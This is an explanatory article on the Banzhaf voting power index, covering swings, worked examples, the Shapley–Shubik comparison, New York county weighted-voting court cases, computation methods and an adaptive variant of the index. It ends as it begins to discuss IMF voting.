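# The Banzhaf power index: unequal voting power and cooperation in coalitions

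## How the Banzhaf index measures power

The Banzhaf power index measures how much influence a member of a voting body has over its decisions. It counts the situations in which that member can change the result by changing their vote. The index is named after John F. Banzhaf III, an American lawyer who published the idea in 1965, although the British scientist Lionel Penrose had worked out the essentials in 1946. Researchers apply it mostly to bodies whose members have unequal votes or rights, such as the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and the US Electoral College.

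The index describes *a priori* power, the power a member has because of the voting rule alone. It leaves out members' opinions, alliances and negotiating skill, all of which affect real decisions, so it is of little use for predicting a particular vote. It is useful for comparing the positions that a rule assigns to different members, and for finding out who gains and loses when the rule changes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which is a formal equality and does not make people equally successful.

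### Votes are not power

Suppose that three voters, A, B and C, hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, and that a proposal needs a simple majority. The voters could be members of a council, disciplined parties in a parliament or shareholders in a company. All three have equal power under the Banzhaf index, even though A has more than three times as many votes as C, because any two of them can pass a proposal together and none can pass one alone.

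No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together: A and B have 85% of the votes, A and C have 63%, and B and C have 52%. Each member therefore needs one ally, and either of the other two is enough. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, concludes from this example that all three have identical power despite their very different weights.

The result depends on the quota (the share of votes that a proposal needs) as much as on the weights. If the same council required 60%, B and C could no longer pass anything together, so A could block every proposal. If it required two thirds, a proposal would need both A and B, and C's 15% would never make a difference. C would then have no power, although it had as much as A under the original quota with the same weights.

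### Simple games, weighted games and swings

Game theorists describe a yes-or-no voting rule as a *simple game*. It consists of a set of members and a list of *winning coalitions*, which are the sets of members whose "yes" votes are enough to pass a proposal. The coalition of all members must win, the empty coalition must lose, and adding members to a winning coalition must never make it lose.

Here, a "coalition" is any set of members who vote "yes". They need not have agreed on anything or spoken to one another, as members of a political coalition normally would have.

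A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves. In the council with a simple majority, the winning coalitions are AB, AC, BC and ABC. The first three are minimal, but ABC is not, because if one member left, the other two would still have a majority.

A *weighted voting game* is a simple game in which each member has a number of votes and a coalition wins when its votes add up to at least the quota. It is usually written [q; w₁, w₂, ...], where q is the quota and w₁, w₂, ... are the members' votes, or weights. The same simple game can be written in many ways. For example, [50; 49, 48, 2] and [2; 1, 1, 1] have exactly the same winning coalitions as the council above, and the second version makes it obvious that the members are equal.

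Some simple games cannot be described by weights. One of Napel's examples amounts to a body of three pairs, AB, CD and EF, in which a proposal passes if both members of at least one pair support it. AB and CD win, so each would have at least q votes, and the four members would have at least 2q in total. But AC and BD lose, so each would have fewer than q votes, and the same four members would have fewer than 2q. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so a measure of power for such games has to be based on the coalitions themselves.

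The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting their swings. A member has a *swing* when they turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it or, equivalently, when the winning coalition would lose if they left. The member is then *critical* to the winning coalition.

To write this as a formula, let v(S) be 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. The number of swings of member i is then

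ηᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The bracket equals 1 when i makes the difference and 0 otherwise. Two measures of power follow from this count:

- The **Banzhaf measure** is ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of members.
- The **Banzhaf index** is ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + ... + ηₙ), the member's swings as a share of everybody's swings.

The other n − 1 members can divide into "yes" and "no" voters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If each of them votes by tossing a fair coin (an assumption that critics dispute), all these divisions are equally likely, and the Banzhaf measure is the probability that member i decides the result.

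In the council with a simple majority, A is critical when exactly one of B and C votes "yes". That happens in two of the four ways B and C can vote, so A's measure is 1/2. B and C are in the same position, so each member's index is 1/3.

### A worked example

LibreTexts' *Calculating Power*, an online textbook, includes the game [8; 6, 3, 2], which is small enough to solve by hand. A proposal must reach the quota of 8 votes, and members A, B and C have 6, 3 and 2. No member can reach the quota alone, which leaves four coalitions to check.

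| Coalition | Votes | Result | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | wins | A and B |
| A, C | 8 | wins | A and C |
| B, C | 5 | loses | none |
| A, B, C | 11 | wins | A |

The coalition of all three still wins if B leaves, because A and C have 8 votes, or if C leaves, because A and B have 9. It loses only if A leaves. In total, A therefore has 3 swings, and B and C have 1 each.

With three members, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is 4, so the Banzhaf measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The members have 5 swings in total, so the Banzhaf indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has three votes and C has two, but they have equal power because each can affect the outcome only by completing a majority with A. The same method works for larger bodies, with a computer counting the swings.

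The measure and the index are easy to confuse. The index shows only how members compare under a single rule, so it may not reflect a change in their power when the rule changes. For example, if three members have one vote each, each has a measure of 1/2 under simple majority. Under unanimity each has a measure of 1/4, because a member's vote decides the result only if both others vote "yes". The index is 1/3 in both cases, so it does not show that each member has lost half their power.

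The measure and the index can even move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, compare [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], which gives the fourth member a vote. The first member's measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8 because there are more ways to find two partners, but the same member's index falls from 1/3 to 1/4 because the fourth member now has a share. Anyone who looked only at the index would wrongly conclude that the first member had become weaker.

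### Dictators, veto players and dummies

Three special positions can arise under a voting rule, and each leaves a clear mark in the count of swings.

A **dictator** is a member whose vote alone settles the result. In [10; 11, 3, 2], A has more votes than the quota, while B and C together have only 5. A is critical in all four ways B and C can vote, so A's measure and index are both 1. B and C have no swings. A dictator must be able to block proposals as well as pass them alone. In [3; 3, 3], each member can pass a proposal alone, but neither can block the other, so neither is a dictator. Shenoy (1982), in *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games*, rules out such cases by requiring that the dictator alone form the only minimal winning coalition.

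A **veto player** is a member who belongs to every winning coalition. Nothing can pass without them, but they may still need others. A is a veto player in [8; 6, 3, 2]. In [10; 7, 6, 2], both A and B are veto players, because no coalition missing either of them reaches 10 votes. A veto player is critical in every winning coalition, so they have as many swings as there are winning coalitions.

A **dummy** is a member who has no swings and therefore belongs to no minimal winning coalition. A dummy can have votes but has no power. In [10; 7, 6, 2], C is a dummy because the only winning coalitions are AB and ABC, and ABC would still win without C's 2 votes. A and B have 2 swings each, so the indices of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

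A veto player can have an index well below 1, even though nobody can overrule it. In [8; 6, 3, 2], A's index is only 3/5. A can block any proposal but needs B or C to pass one. When only one of them joins A, that partner is critical too, so its swing is included in the total by which A's swings are divided.

In the extreme case of unanimity, every member has a veto and exactly one swing, so with five members each has an index of 1/5. The Banzhaf measure is lower, at 1/16, because a member's vote is decisive only when all four others vote "yes", which is one of the 16 ways they can divide. In the other 15, at least one of them blocks the proposal.

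The American sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguishes the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. The power to prevent action is the probability that a member is critical given that a proposal has passed, and the power to initiate action is the same probability given that a proposal has failed.

In [8; 6, 3, 2], three of the eight possible divisions pass a proposal and five do not. A is critical in all three that pass, and could reverse three of the five that fail. A's power to prevent is therefore 1, as expected for a veto player, and its power to initiate is 3/5. For B and C, the figures are 1/3 and 1/5. The Banzhaf measure combines the two kinds of power in one number, but they are worth considering separately when a veto is at issue.

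### Power and success

Penrose started from a different idea, that decisions should go the way a member voted more often if that member is more powerful. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, how often a member gets the result they voted for is exactly related to their Banzhaf measure.

Consider a member whose Banzhaf measure is β′. With probability β′ the member is critical, the result follows their vote, and they are certain to be on the winning side. With probability 1 − β′ the others have already settled the result. The member's own coin then agrees with it half the time. The chance of being on the winning side is therefore

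β′ × 1 + (1 − β′) × ½ = ½ + ½β′.

In [8; 6, 3, 2], A is on the winning side with probability 7/8, and B and C each with probability 5/8. A dictator is always on the winning side, while a dummy is on it half the time despite having a Banzhaf measure of 0.

The dummy's success is pure luck. Penrose's definition of power removes this luck by doubling the chance of success and subtracting 1, which gives a dummy 0 and a dictator 1. A list of votes won is therefore poor evidence of influence in a real voting body. It is even weaker evidence if members tend to agree, because the formula holds only when all divisions are equally likely. A dummy who shares the majority's views will win nearly every vote without affecting any of them.

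Felsenthal and Machover use a thought experiment to express the Banzhaf measure as a price. An outsider will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if the council rejects it. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' views. One member offers to sell their vote, and the price is the most the outsider should be willing to pay for it.

Under [8; 6, 3, 2], the bill passes in three divisions out of eight, so the outsider expects to lose £250,000. If the outsider buys A's vote and casts it for the bill, the bill fails only if B and C both vote "no". It then has a three in four chance of passing, and the outsider expects to gain £500,000. A's vote is worth the difference, £750,000, which in millions of pounds equals A's Banzhaf measure of 0.75. By the same calculation, B's and C's votes are worth £250,000 each, and a dummy's vote would be worth nothing.

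### The Shapley–Shubik index

The main alternative to the Banzhaf index is the Shapley–Shubik index, published eleven years before Banzhaf's article. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) used game theory to estimate how a voting rule divides power among the members of a legislature or committee. Their method considers every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the *pivotal* member is the one whose arrival first makes the coalition win. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

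Three members can join in six orders. For [8; 6, 3, 2] they are:

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6, 9, 11 | B |
| A, C, B | 6, 8, 11 | C |
| B, A, C | 3, 9, 11 | A |
| B, C, A | 3, 5, 11 | A |
| C, A, B | 2, 8, 11 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 5, 11 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. Their Shapley-Shubik indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, compared with Banzhaf indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

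Both calculations use the same five swings but weight them differently. In the Shapley–Shubik index, a swing in which a member joins s others counts for s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where n! is the number of possible orders. A's swings on joining B alone and C alone each count for 1/6. A's swing on joining both counts for 2/6, because B and C can arrive before A in two orders. The Banzhaf index counts each of these swings once.

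The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can also each be derived from their own set of axioms, without assuming that members vote by coin toss or join a coalition in random order. In a weighted voting game, the two indices never rank members in opposite orders, but they can differ in how large they make the gaps between members.

### Influence and prizes

The more important difference is what the two indices are meant to measure. Felsenthal, Machover and a colleague named the two ideas in 1998. *Influence power*, or I-power, is the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome. *Prize power*, or P-power, is the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect from being in a winning coalition. The Banzhaf measure quantifies influence power, while Shapley and Shubik's index belongs to the theory of prize power.

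Influence power suits a body that decides on policies. If a council passes a clean-air law, everyone breathes the same air, including the members who voted against the law. Each member can vote on the bill's merits without bargaining, and even in secret. Prize power suits a vote whose winners divide something among themselves, such as money or government posts. Members then have to agree on the division before they vote. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, point out that such agreements make no sense under a secret ballot, because nobody could check who had kept their word.

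Coleman thought that prizes were the exception and that the usual problem was "controlling the action of the collectivity". His example of the exception was an American party convention, where the winning candidate has favours to distribute among the delegations that supported him.

The distinction matters when members bargain. Suppose that A, B and C are to divide £100 under [8; 6, 3, 2], and that any winning coalition can impose a division. A's Banzhaf index of 60% is no reason to expect A to receive £60, because it measures A's share of the swings and its calculation doesn't involve money or offers. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is meant to estimate shares, gives A about £67.

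A third approach, the *nucleolus*, gives A everything. This method from game theory selects the division that gives coalitions the least reason to object. If B receives anything, A and C can drop B and split B's money. If C receives anything, A and B can do the same to C. Only a division that gives A the full £100 is safe from such objections. Montero (2004) argues that the nucleolus can compete with Shapley and Shubik's approach as a measure of prize power, but considers it a weakness that members who are not dummies may receive nothing. B and C are not dummies, since A needs one of them to win, but they receive nothing because A can always play them off against each other.

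The theories therefore make quite different predictions for the same three members, and choosing between them requires observing actual bargaining. Felsenthal and Machover doubt whether prize power can have a consistent mathematical form at all. If people divide money in proportions far from the Banzhaf index, that would refute only the assumption that influence over a decision is the same as a share of the proceeds, not the index as a measure of influence.

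### Origin of the index

Penrose, who worked mainly in genetics and psychiatry, published his measure in 1946 with the newly founded United Nations in mind, but political scientists overlooked it for about half a century. Most of them therefore thought the subject began with Shapley and Shubik's 1954 article, and came to regard voting power as a branch of game theory. Banzhaf independently had the same idea as Penrose in 1965. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that each person's vote should, as far as possible, be worth the same as any other person's, and Banzhaf wanted to show that weighted voting was a bad way to comply. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome, and compared legislators by the ratio of these counts. His followers later divided each count by the total so that the shares add up to 1. Coleman, apparently unaware of Banzhaf,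 developed his own measures in the paper that RAND issued in 1968 and that was published in 1971. He also criticised the emphasis on prizes, but with little effect. Many researchers continued to treat the Banzhaf index as a share of a fixed quantity, and Felsenthal and Machover admit that they once made this mistake too.

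## County boards in New York: members without power and an unintended veto

Many county boards in New York State give each town one supervisor, although the largest town may have many times the population of the smallest. To compensate, the boards weight the supervisors' votes. Banzhaf used his index to show how badly such weighting can go wrong, and New York's highest court soon made his reasoning a legal requirement. Sixteen counties still use weighted voting. Two opposite problems have arisen in these counties. Some towns had votes that could never affect the outcome, and one town gained a veto because the weights were meant to give it no more than its fair share of power.

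### Three supervisors without power

Nassau County, on Long Island, had six supervisors from five municipalities, including two from Hempstead, the largest. The online textbook section *Calculating Power: Banzhaf Power Index* gives the weighted voting game [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2] for the board that Banzhaf criticised.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
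| Hempstead 1 | 31 | 27.0% | 16 | 1/3 |
| Hempstead 2 | 31 | 27.0% | 16 | 1/3 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 24.3% | 16 | 1/3 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 18.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the three largest members can pass a proposal. The Hempstead supervisors have 62 votes together, and either of them has 59 with Oyster Bay. But a Hempstead supervisor supported only by the three small members has 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes, two short of the quota.

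Each large member is therefore critical when exactly one of the other two votes "yes". This can happen in two ways, and in each case the three small members can vote in eight ways, so each large member has 16 swings. The small members have no swings, so North Hempstead had no more power than Glen Cove, although it had more than ten times as many votes.

The other members gain nothing from a dummy's consent. Suppose that Oyster Bay and one Hempstead supervisor want a road programme that serves only their own towns. They can pass it without North Hempstead, and North Hempstead cannot help the other Hempstead supervisor stop it, so nobody has a reason to add a road there in exchange for its 21 votes. An outsider who wanted to buy votes, as in Felsenthal and Machover's thought experiment, should pay nothing even for all three small members' votes together. Those supervisors could still try to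 persuade their colleagues. Luxembourg was also a dummy in the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community.

The count also assumes that Hempstead's two supervisors vote independently. If they always voted together, their 62 votes would make Hempstead a dictator, and Oyster Bay would become a dummy too.

### Power must match population

The case that brought the index into New York law concerned two other counties, Washington and Saratoga. Every town there had one vote, although Washington County's towns ranged from 426 residents to 11,012. Both counties proposed weighted voting instead. Washington County's plan gave each town one vote for every 279 residents and divided the votes of its largest town, Kingsbury, among three supervisors with 13 votes each.

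The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected both plans because the counties had not shown that the plans were fair. Chief Judge Fuld (1967), in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, cited Banzhaf's article and ruled that a representative's power to affect legislation by voting must roughly match the constituency's share of the population. A plan would fail if a legislator who represented 60% of the population cast 60% of the votes, because that legislator would have all the power under simple majority. It would also fail if a legislator who represented 5% of the population could never cast a decisive vote, even if the weights looked fair.

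Fuld distinguished this power from influence. Some legislators sway others through expertise, wealth or reputation, and he found nothing unconstitutional in that. Practical experience with a plan would therefore not help to judge it, because the only criterion was each legislator's theoretical power.

Measuring that power required a computer, and Fuld made the boards responsible for supplying the analysis. Courts normally presume that a legislature's considered judgement is constitutional, but he reasoned that a board that had adopted weighted voting without doing the calculations had not made a considered judgement. He also warned that such cases could drag the courts into a "mathematical quagmire".

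Judge Breitel dissented, objecting that the majority had reversed the burden of proof without any evidence that the plans were unfair. He thought the alternatives were no better. He argued that merging small towns into larger districts would drown out their residents, while a board with enough members to avoid this would be too big to deliberate. He would have let the counties experiment within limits, one of which was that no single populous town should have "virtual power to enact or veto legislation" through one representative.

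Nassau County had particular trouble meeting the new standard because more than half of its residents lived in Hempstead. If votes were proportional to population, Hempstead's supervisors could together pass any measure. But giving them less than half the votes would deny a majority of residents a majority on the board, and a state court had already struck down the county's charter for that reason in 1968.

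In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, the federal judge Spatt (1993) recounts how the board tried to resolve this dilemma in 1972. It gave Hempstead 70 of 130 votes and set the majority at 71. The other four members had 32, 23, 3 and 2 votes. Glen Cove still had only 2, but it was no longer a dummy, because it could provide the one vote that Hempstead's supervisors now lacked. Its Banzhaf index rose from 0 to 5.6%, about three times its share of the population.

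A trial court rejected this plan as well, because a majority of residents still could not pass anything through their own representatives. The Court of Appeals reversed the decision in 1973. It compared each municipality's share of power with its share of the population. Glen Cove had 3.8 percentage points too much power and North Hempstead had 3.5 too little. The court considered this range of 7.3 points tolerable given Hempstead's unusual size. The US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in 1974 without a full hearing.

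### The federal courts and the index

Federal judges were more sceptical. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis*, a 1971 case about legislative districts in Indiana, the Supreme Court declined to rely on Banzhaf's method. The justices called it theoretical and objected that it left out party, race, past voting and anything else that affects real elections.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in 1989, in *Board of Estimate v. Morris*. New York City's Board of Estimate controlled land use and helped set the budget. Its three citywide officials had two votes each, and its five borough presidents had one each. Brooklyn and Staten Island therefore had equal votes, although Brooklyn had about six times as many residents.

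Courts usually measure inequality by adding the percentage by which the best-represented district is above the average to the percentage by which the worst-represented is below it. Counting residents per representative gave a total of 78%, even after allowing for the citywide officials. The city preferred the Banzhaf index, which gave 30.8% on matters other than the budget. The US Supreme Court used the population count and found the board unconstitutional.

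It reasoned that a population count at least ensures that legislators represent districts of similar size. Determining whether those districts have equal power over the results would be "a difficult and ever-changing task", it said, and a formula that left out the legislature's daily work could not do it. The federal judges thus rejected the index for ignoring politics, which is what Fuld had wanted a standard to do.

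Nassau County, meanwhile, had adopted new weights in 1982, with a majority of 65 out of 108 votes.

| Municipality | Share of population | Votes | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 15 + 13 | 53.8% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 11 | 21.2% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 9 | 17.3% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 1 | 1.9% |

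A first challenge to these weights, *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, failed in 1984 because the federal appeals court considered itself bound by the Supreme Court's 1974 dismissal. After *Morris*, eight voters from Hempstead and Glen Cove tried again, and their case came before Spatt.

The voters attacked the allocation as well as the principle. Long Beach had about 38% more residents than Glen Cove but three times the power. When a decision needed two thirds of the votes, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead had nine swings each, although North Hempstead had only about two thirds of Oyster Bay's population. The county replied that it used the index only to allocate votes, not to measure deviations from equality, and that *Morris* was not about weighted voting.

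The voters' best argument was that Hempstead's two supervisors belonged to the same party and nearly always voted together. Banzhaf had said that Hempstead's power was not simply the total of its two representatives' power. If Hempstead is treated as one member with 58 votes, the game becomes [65; 58, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Hempstead then has a veto and an index of 70%, Oyster Bay, North Hempstead and Long Beach have 10% each, and Glen Cove is a dummy again, because 58 + 6 is one vote short. The county's figures looked close to the population shares only because they assumed that Hempstead's two supervisors voted independently.

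The court found that the county's weighted voting violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional basis for "one person, one vote." Weighted voting continued in other New York counties, which still follow Fuld's standard.

### Counting swings by computer

Listing every coalition is tedious even for six members. A quicker method groups the coalitions of the other members by their total weight, because two coalitions with the same total have the same effect on a member's swings. For a member with w votes under a quota q, it works as follows:

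1. Leave that member out, and start with the empty coalition, which has a total of 0.
2. Bring in the other members one at a time. Each newcomer doubles the number of coalitions: every existing coalition remains, and a copy of it appears with the newcomer's votes added. Record only how many coalitions have each total.
3. Add up the coalitions whose totals lie between q − w and q − 1. They lose without the member and win with the member, so they are the member's swings.

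North Hempstead has 21 votes on Banzhaf's board and the quota is 58, so it has a swing only when the other members of a coalition have between 37 and 57 votes. The 32 coalitions of the other five members fall into four groups.

| Votes of the others | Number of coalitions | Votes with North Hempstead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 21 to 25 | loses either way |
| 28 to 35 | 12 | 49 to 56 | loses either way |
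| 59 to 66 | 12 | 80 to 87 | wins either way |
| 90 to 94 | 4 | 111 to 115 | wins either way |

No coalition of the others has between 37 and 57 votes, so North Hempstead has no swings.

Mathematicians write the same procedure as a product of polynomials. Each of the other members contributes a factor (1 + xʷ), where w is now that member's own weight, and the number in front of xᵗ in the product is the number of coalitions with t votes. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, multiply the factors for all members once, then divide out each member's factor in turn instead of starting again. The number of steps for the whole board grows roughly as n + q log q, where n is the number of members and q is the quota. The best earlier methods needed about n × q steps.

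The problem is nevertheless hard in general. A member with a single vote has a swing only if some of the other members' weights add up to exactly q − 1. Checking whether this member is a dummy is therefore a subset sum problem, for which no known method is fast for every set of numbers. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) uses a reduction from subset sum to show that the calculation stays hard even for some special patterns of weights. Counting all the swings is *#P-complete*, which means it is among the hardest counting problems in which any single solution is easy to check.

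The calculation is still easy for a board of 21 members, because the other 20 can divide in only 2²⁰ ways, about a million. It is also manageable for larger bodies if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. With 100,000 votes in total and a quota of 75,000, the list of totals has about 75,000 entries, and a computer has to go through it once for each member. The calculation becomes impractical when there are many members and their weights have dozens of digits, because there are too many possible totals to list.

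### Choosing weights to match a target

Fuld's standard requires the opposite calculation. A county knows how much power each town should have and must find weights that produce it. Researchers call this the *inverse problem*. Given a quota and a target share mᵢ for each member, it asks for the weights that make the total error

|m₁ − β₁| + |m₂ − β₂| + ... + |mₙ − βₙ|

as small as possible, where βᵢ is the Banzhaf index of member i.

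Voting power usually can't match population exactly, because only a limited number of different games are possible with a given number of members. With three members, the indices are always 1, 0 and 0; 1/2, 1/2 and 0; 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5; or 1/3 each. If three towns have 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, the closest available split of power is 60%, 20% and 20%. Larger boards have many more possible games and can come much closer.

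They also take much longer to search. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (de Keijzer, Klos and Zhang, 2012) finds the best weights by going through every possible weighted voting game, but this is feasible only for small boards because the time it takes rises steeply with the number of members. Most other methods start with a guess, calculate the index, adjust the weights of members who have too much or too little power, and repeat. These methods are not guaranteed to find the best weights. *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (de Nijs and Wilmer, 2012) tests one of them and finds that it often fails to improve on its starting weights.

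### Victor's veto

Ontario County, near Rochester, has a board of 21 supervisors and needs separate sets of weights for decisions that require 1/2, 3/5, 2/3 or 3/4 of the votes. It commissioned a mathematician to calculate them. The results surprised her and her co-authors enough that they wrote *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026).

The largest town, Victor, has 14.1% of the county's population. The next largest, Farmington, has 12.6%.

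| Quota | Victor's weight | Victor's Banzhaf index | Farmington's weight | Farmington's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| 3/5 | 13.7% | 14.1% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| 2/3 | 14.9% | 14.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| 3/4 | 26.6% | 14.1% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

All four sets of weights are excellent by Fuld's standard, since every town's power matches its population almost exactly. But at a quota of 3/4, the 20 supervisors from the other towns together have only 73.4% of the votes, so nothing can pass without Victor. The weights that best satisfy the majority opinion in *Iannucci* therefore produce what Breitel's dissent called patently defective.

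This happens because the index is calculated as if each member voted by tossing a fair coin. The "yes" votes then usually come to about half of the total weight and seldom reach three quarters. The index at a three-quarters quota depends only on those rare, large coalitions, which contain most members whatever their weights.

This limits the power of a heavy member because a member's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include the member minus the number that do not. Every winning coalition without the member would still win if the member joined, so subtracting cancels these pairs and leaves only the coalitions in which the member is critical. A member can therefore never have more swings than there are winning coalitions, and a veto player already has that many.

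Victor has reached this maximum. Farmington's index is 89% of Victor's, so by the same identity Farmington belongs to about 95% of all winning coalitions. Victor is supposed to have slightly more power than Farmington, which leaves only the small range between 95% and 100%, and the search gave Victor so much extra weight that it reached 100%.

The difference between Victor's veto and Farmington's 95% hardly matters if supervisors vote by coin toss, but it matters a good deal if they usually agree with one another. If 20 of the 21 supervisors support a proposal that needs three quarters of the votes, it passes easily when Farmington is the lone opponent but fails when Victor is. Victor's supervisor could therefore ask for something in return for supporting any such proposal, and no other supervisor could do this alone.

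The effect does not depend on the particular populations of Ontario County. de Raaij and colleagues worked out what happens to the Banzhaf index as a board grows and each member's share of the weight shrinks. At a quota above one half, the power of a member with w votes becomes proportional to

(rʷ − 1) / (rʷ + 1),

where r is a number greater than 1 that rises with the quota. This quantity can never exceed 1, so each additional vote brings less power than the one before. For example, if two thirds of the members have one vote, one third have two votes and the quota is 4/5, a member with two votes has only 1.66 times the power of a member with one. To give that member twice the power, a county would have to assign more than twice the votes.

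### Letting the quota set the chance of a "yes"

The remedy that de Raaij and colleagues propose is to change the coins. In their *adaptive Banzhaf index*, each member votes "yes" with a probability equal to the quota, so that at a quota of 3/4 each votes "yes" three times out of four. The "yes" votes then tend to come close to the quota, where a single member can make a difference. Swings keep their usual definition, but some now count for more than others. If p is the probability of a "yes" vote, a swing in which member i joins a coalition of s others counts for

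pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ.

Adding these up gives the adaptive measure, and dividing that by the total for all members gives the index. When p = 1/2, every swing counts equally and the index is the ordinary Banzhaf index.

The paper's example has three members with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and a quota of 0.6, which a coalition must exceed. The third member needs one of the other two to win, and those two cannot win without the third, so this is the same simple game as [8; 6, 3, 2] with the members in a different order. The ordinary index is 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5.

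For the adaptive index, each member votes "yes" with probability 0.6:

- The first member is critical when the third votes "yes" and the second votes "no", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The same goes for the second member, with the roles of the first two exchanged.
- The third member is critical unless both of the others vote "no", which has a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

The three figures add up to 1.32, so the index is 2/11, 2/11 and 7/11. The third member's share rises from 60% to about 64%.

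A weakness of this index is that it can change even when the winning coalitions stay the same. If the quota in this example were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the same coalitions would win, but the measures would be 0.21, 0.21 and 0.91, and the third member's index would rise to about 68%. The index therefore measures something besides the members' ability to affect the result. It also does not work for games that have no weights or quota, such as Napel's three pairs.

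De Raaij and colleagues reply that the quota is fixed by law when a county chooses its weights, and that on a large board even a small change in the quota changes which coalitions win. This defence is reasonable for a county that has to set weights, but less convincing for a researcher comparing voting rules, because two descriptions of the same rule can lead to different answers.

The main argument for the adaptive index is a limit theorem. If a board keeps growing while its members' weights stay bounded, the ratio of any two members' adaptive power approaches the ratio of their weights. The theorem requires that the weights that keep recurring have no common divisor greater than 1. The corresponding result for the ordinary Banzhaf index holds only at a quota of 1/2. De Raaij and colleagues also prove that no other probability of voting "yes" gives proportional results for every quota, as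 long as all members vote independently with the same probability.

The theorem offers no guarantee for a board with a few heavy members. For every quota above 1/2 and every probability of voting "yes", the same paper constructs cases in which the best possible weights give a veto to a member who should have almost no power. For example, suppose the quota is 3/4, one member has half the weight, another has a sixth, and many tiny members share the remaining third. About three quarters of the tiny members vote "yes", contributing about a quarter of the total weight. Adding the largest member's half brings the total to about 3/4, which is the quota.

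The tiny members are then often critical. As their number grows, their combined power grows without limit, while the largest member's measure cannot exceed 1. The largest member's share therefore shrinks towards zero, although nothing can pass without it. If a county had populations in these proportions, the weights would match them perfectly and still give the largest member an undeserved veto. De Raaij and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare under the adaptive index, because they depend on an exact coincidence between the weights and the quota.

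The ordinary index can also err in the other direction. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) includes a game in which one member has 5% of the weight and nearly all the power, and such discrepancies have no upper limit. This can happen when many tiny members' coin tosses roughly cancel out, leaving a single larger member to decide.

To see how often the problem arises, de Raaij and colleagues calculated new weights for all 16 New York counties with weighted voting, at a quota of 3/4. With the ordinary index, the largest town always received more weight than its share of the population, in some cases more than twice as much. In seven counties this gave it a veto although it had less than a quarter of the residents. With the adaptive index, the largest town always received slightly less than its share, and none gained an undeserved veto. However, the largest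 town in Hamilton County, Indian Lake, fell just short of a veto under the adaptive index, although it has about 27% of the population.

Because Hamilton County has only nine towns, the best weights could be found exactly, which confirmed that the search method had not caused the distortion. Under the ordinary index, the exact solution gave Indian Lake even more excess weight than the search had. But the adaptive index had a larger total error between power and population in the exact solution, 0.062 compared with 0.024 for the ordinary index. On a small board, weights that look fairer can therefore fit the legal standard less closely.

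In these tests, the adaptive index keeps weights close to populations, as intended. The index relies on the assumption that supervisors vote "yes" three quarters of the time when a measure needs three quarters of the votes. The tests do not confirm this assumption, which is as artificial as the fair coin, but it avoids basing the whole calculation on votes that almost never happen.

### The International Monetary Fund

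The same distortion affects the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty and gives its members votes according to their financial contributions. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) describes its structure as of March 2025. The IMF has 191 member countries, but 25 executive directors, most of whom represent groups of countries, make the daily decisions. Depending on the subject, a decision needs 50%, 70% or 85% of the votes.

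Any director with more than 15% of the votes can block a decision that needs 85%. Only the United States has that many, with about 16.5% in 2025. It had 17.5% in 2002, when the economist Dennis Leech estimated that its Banzhaf index at the 85% quota was only 6.5%.

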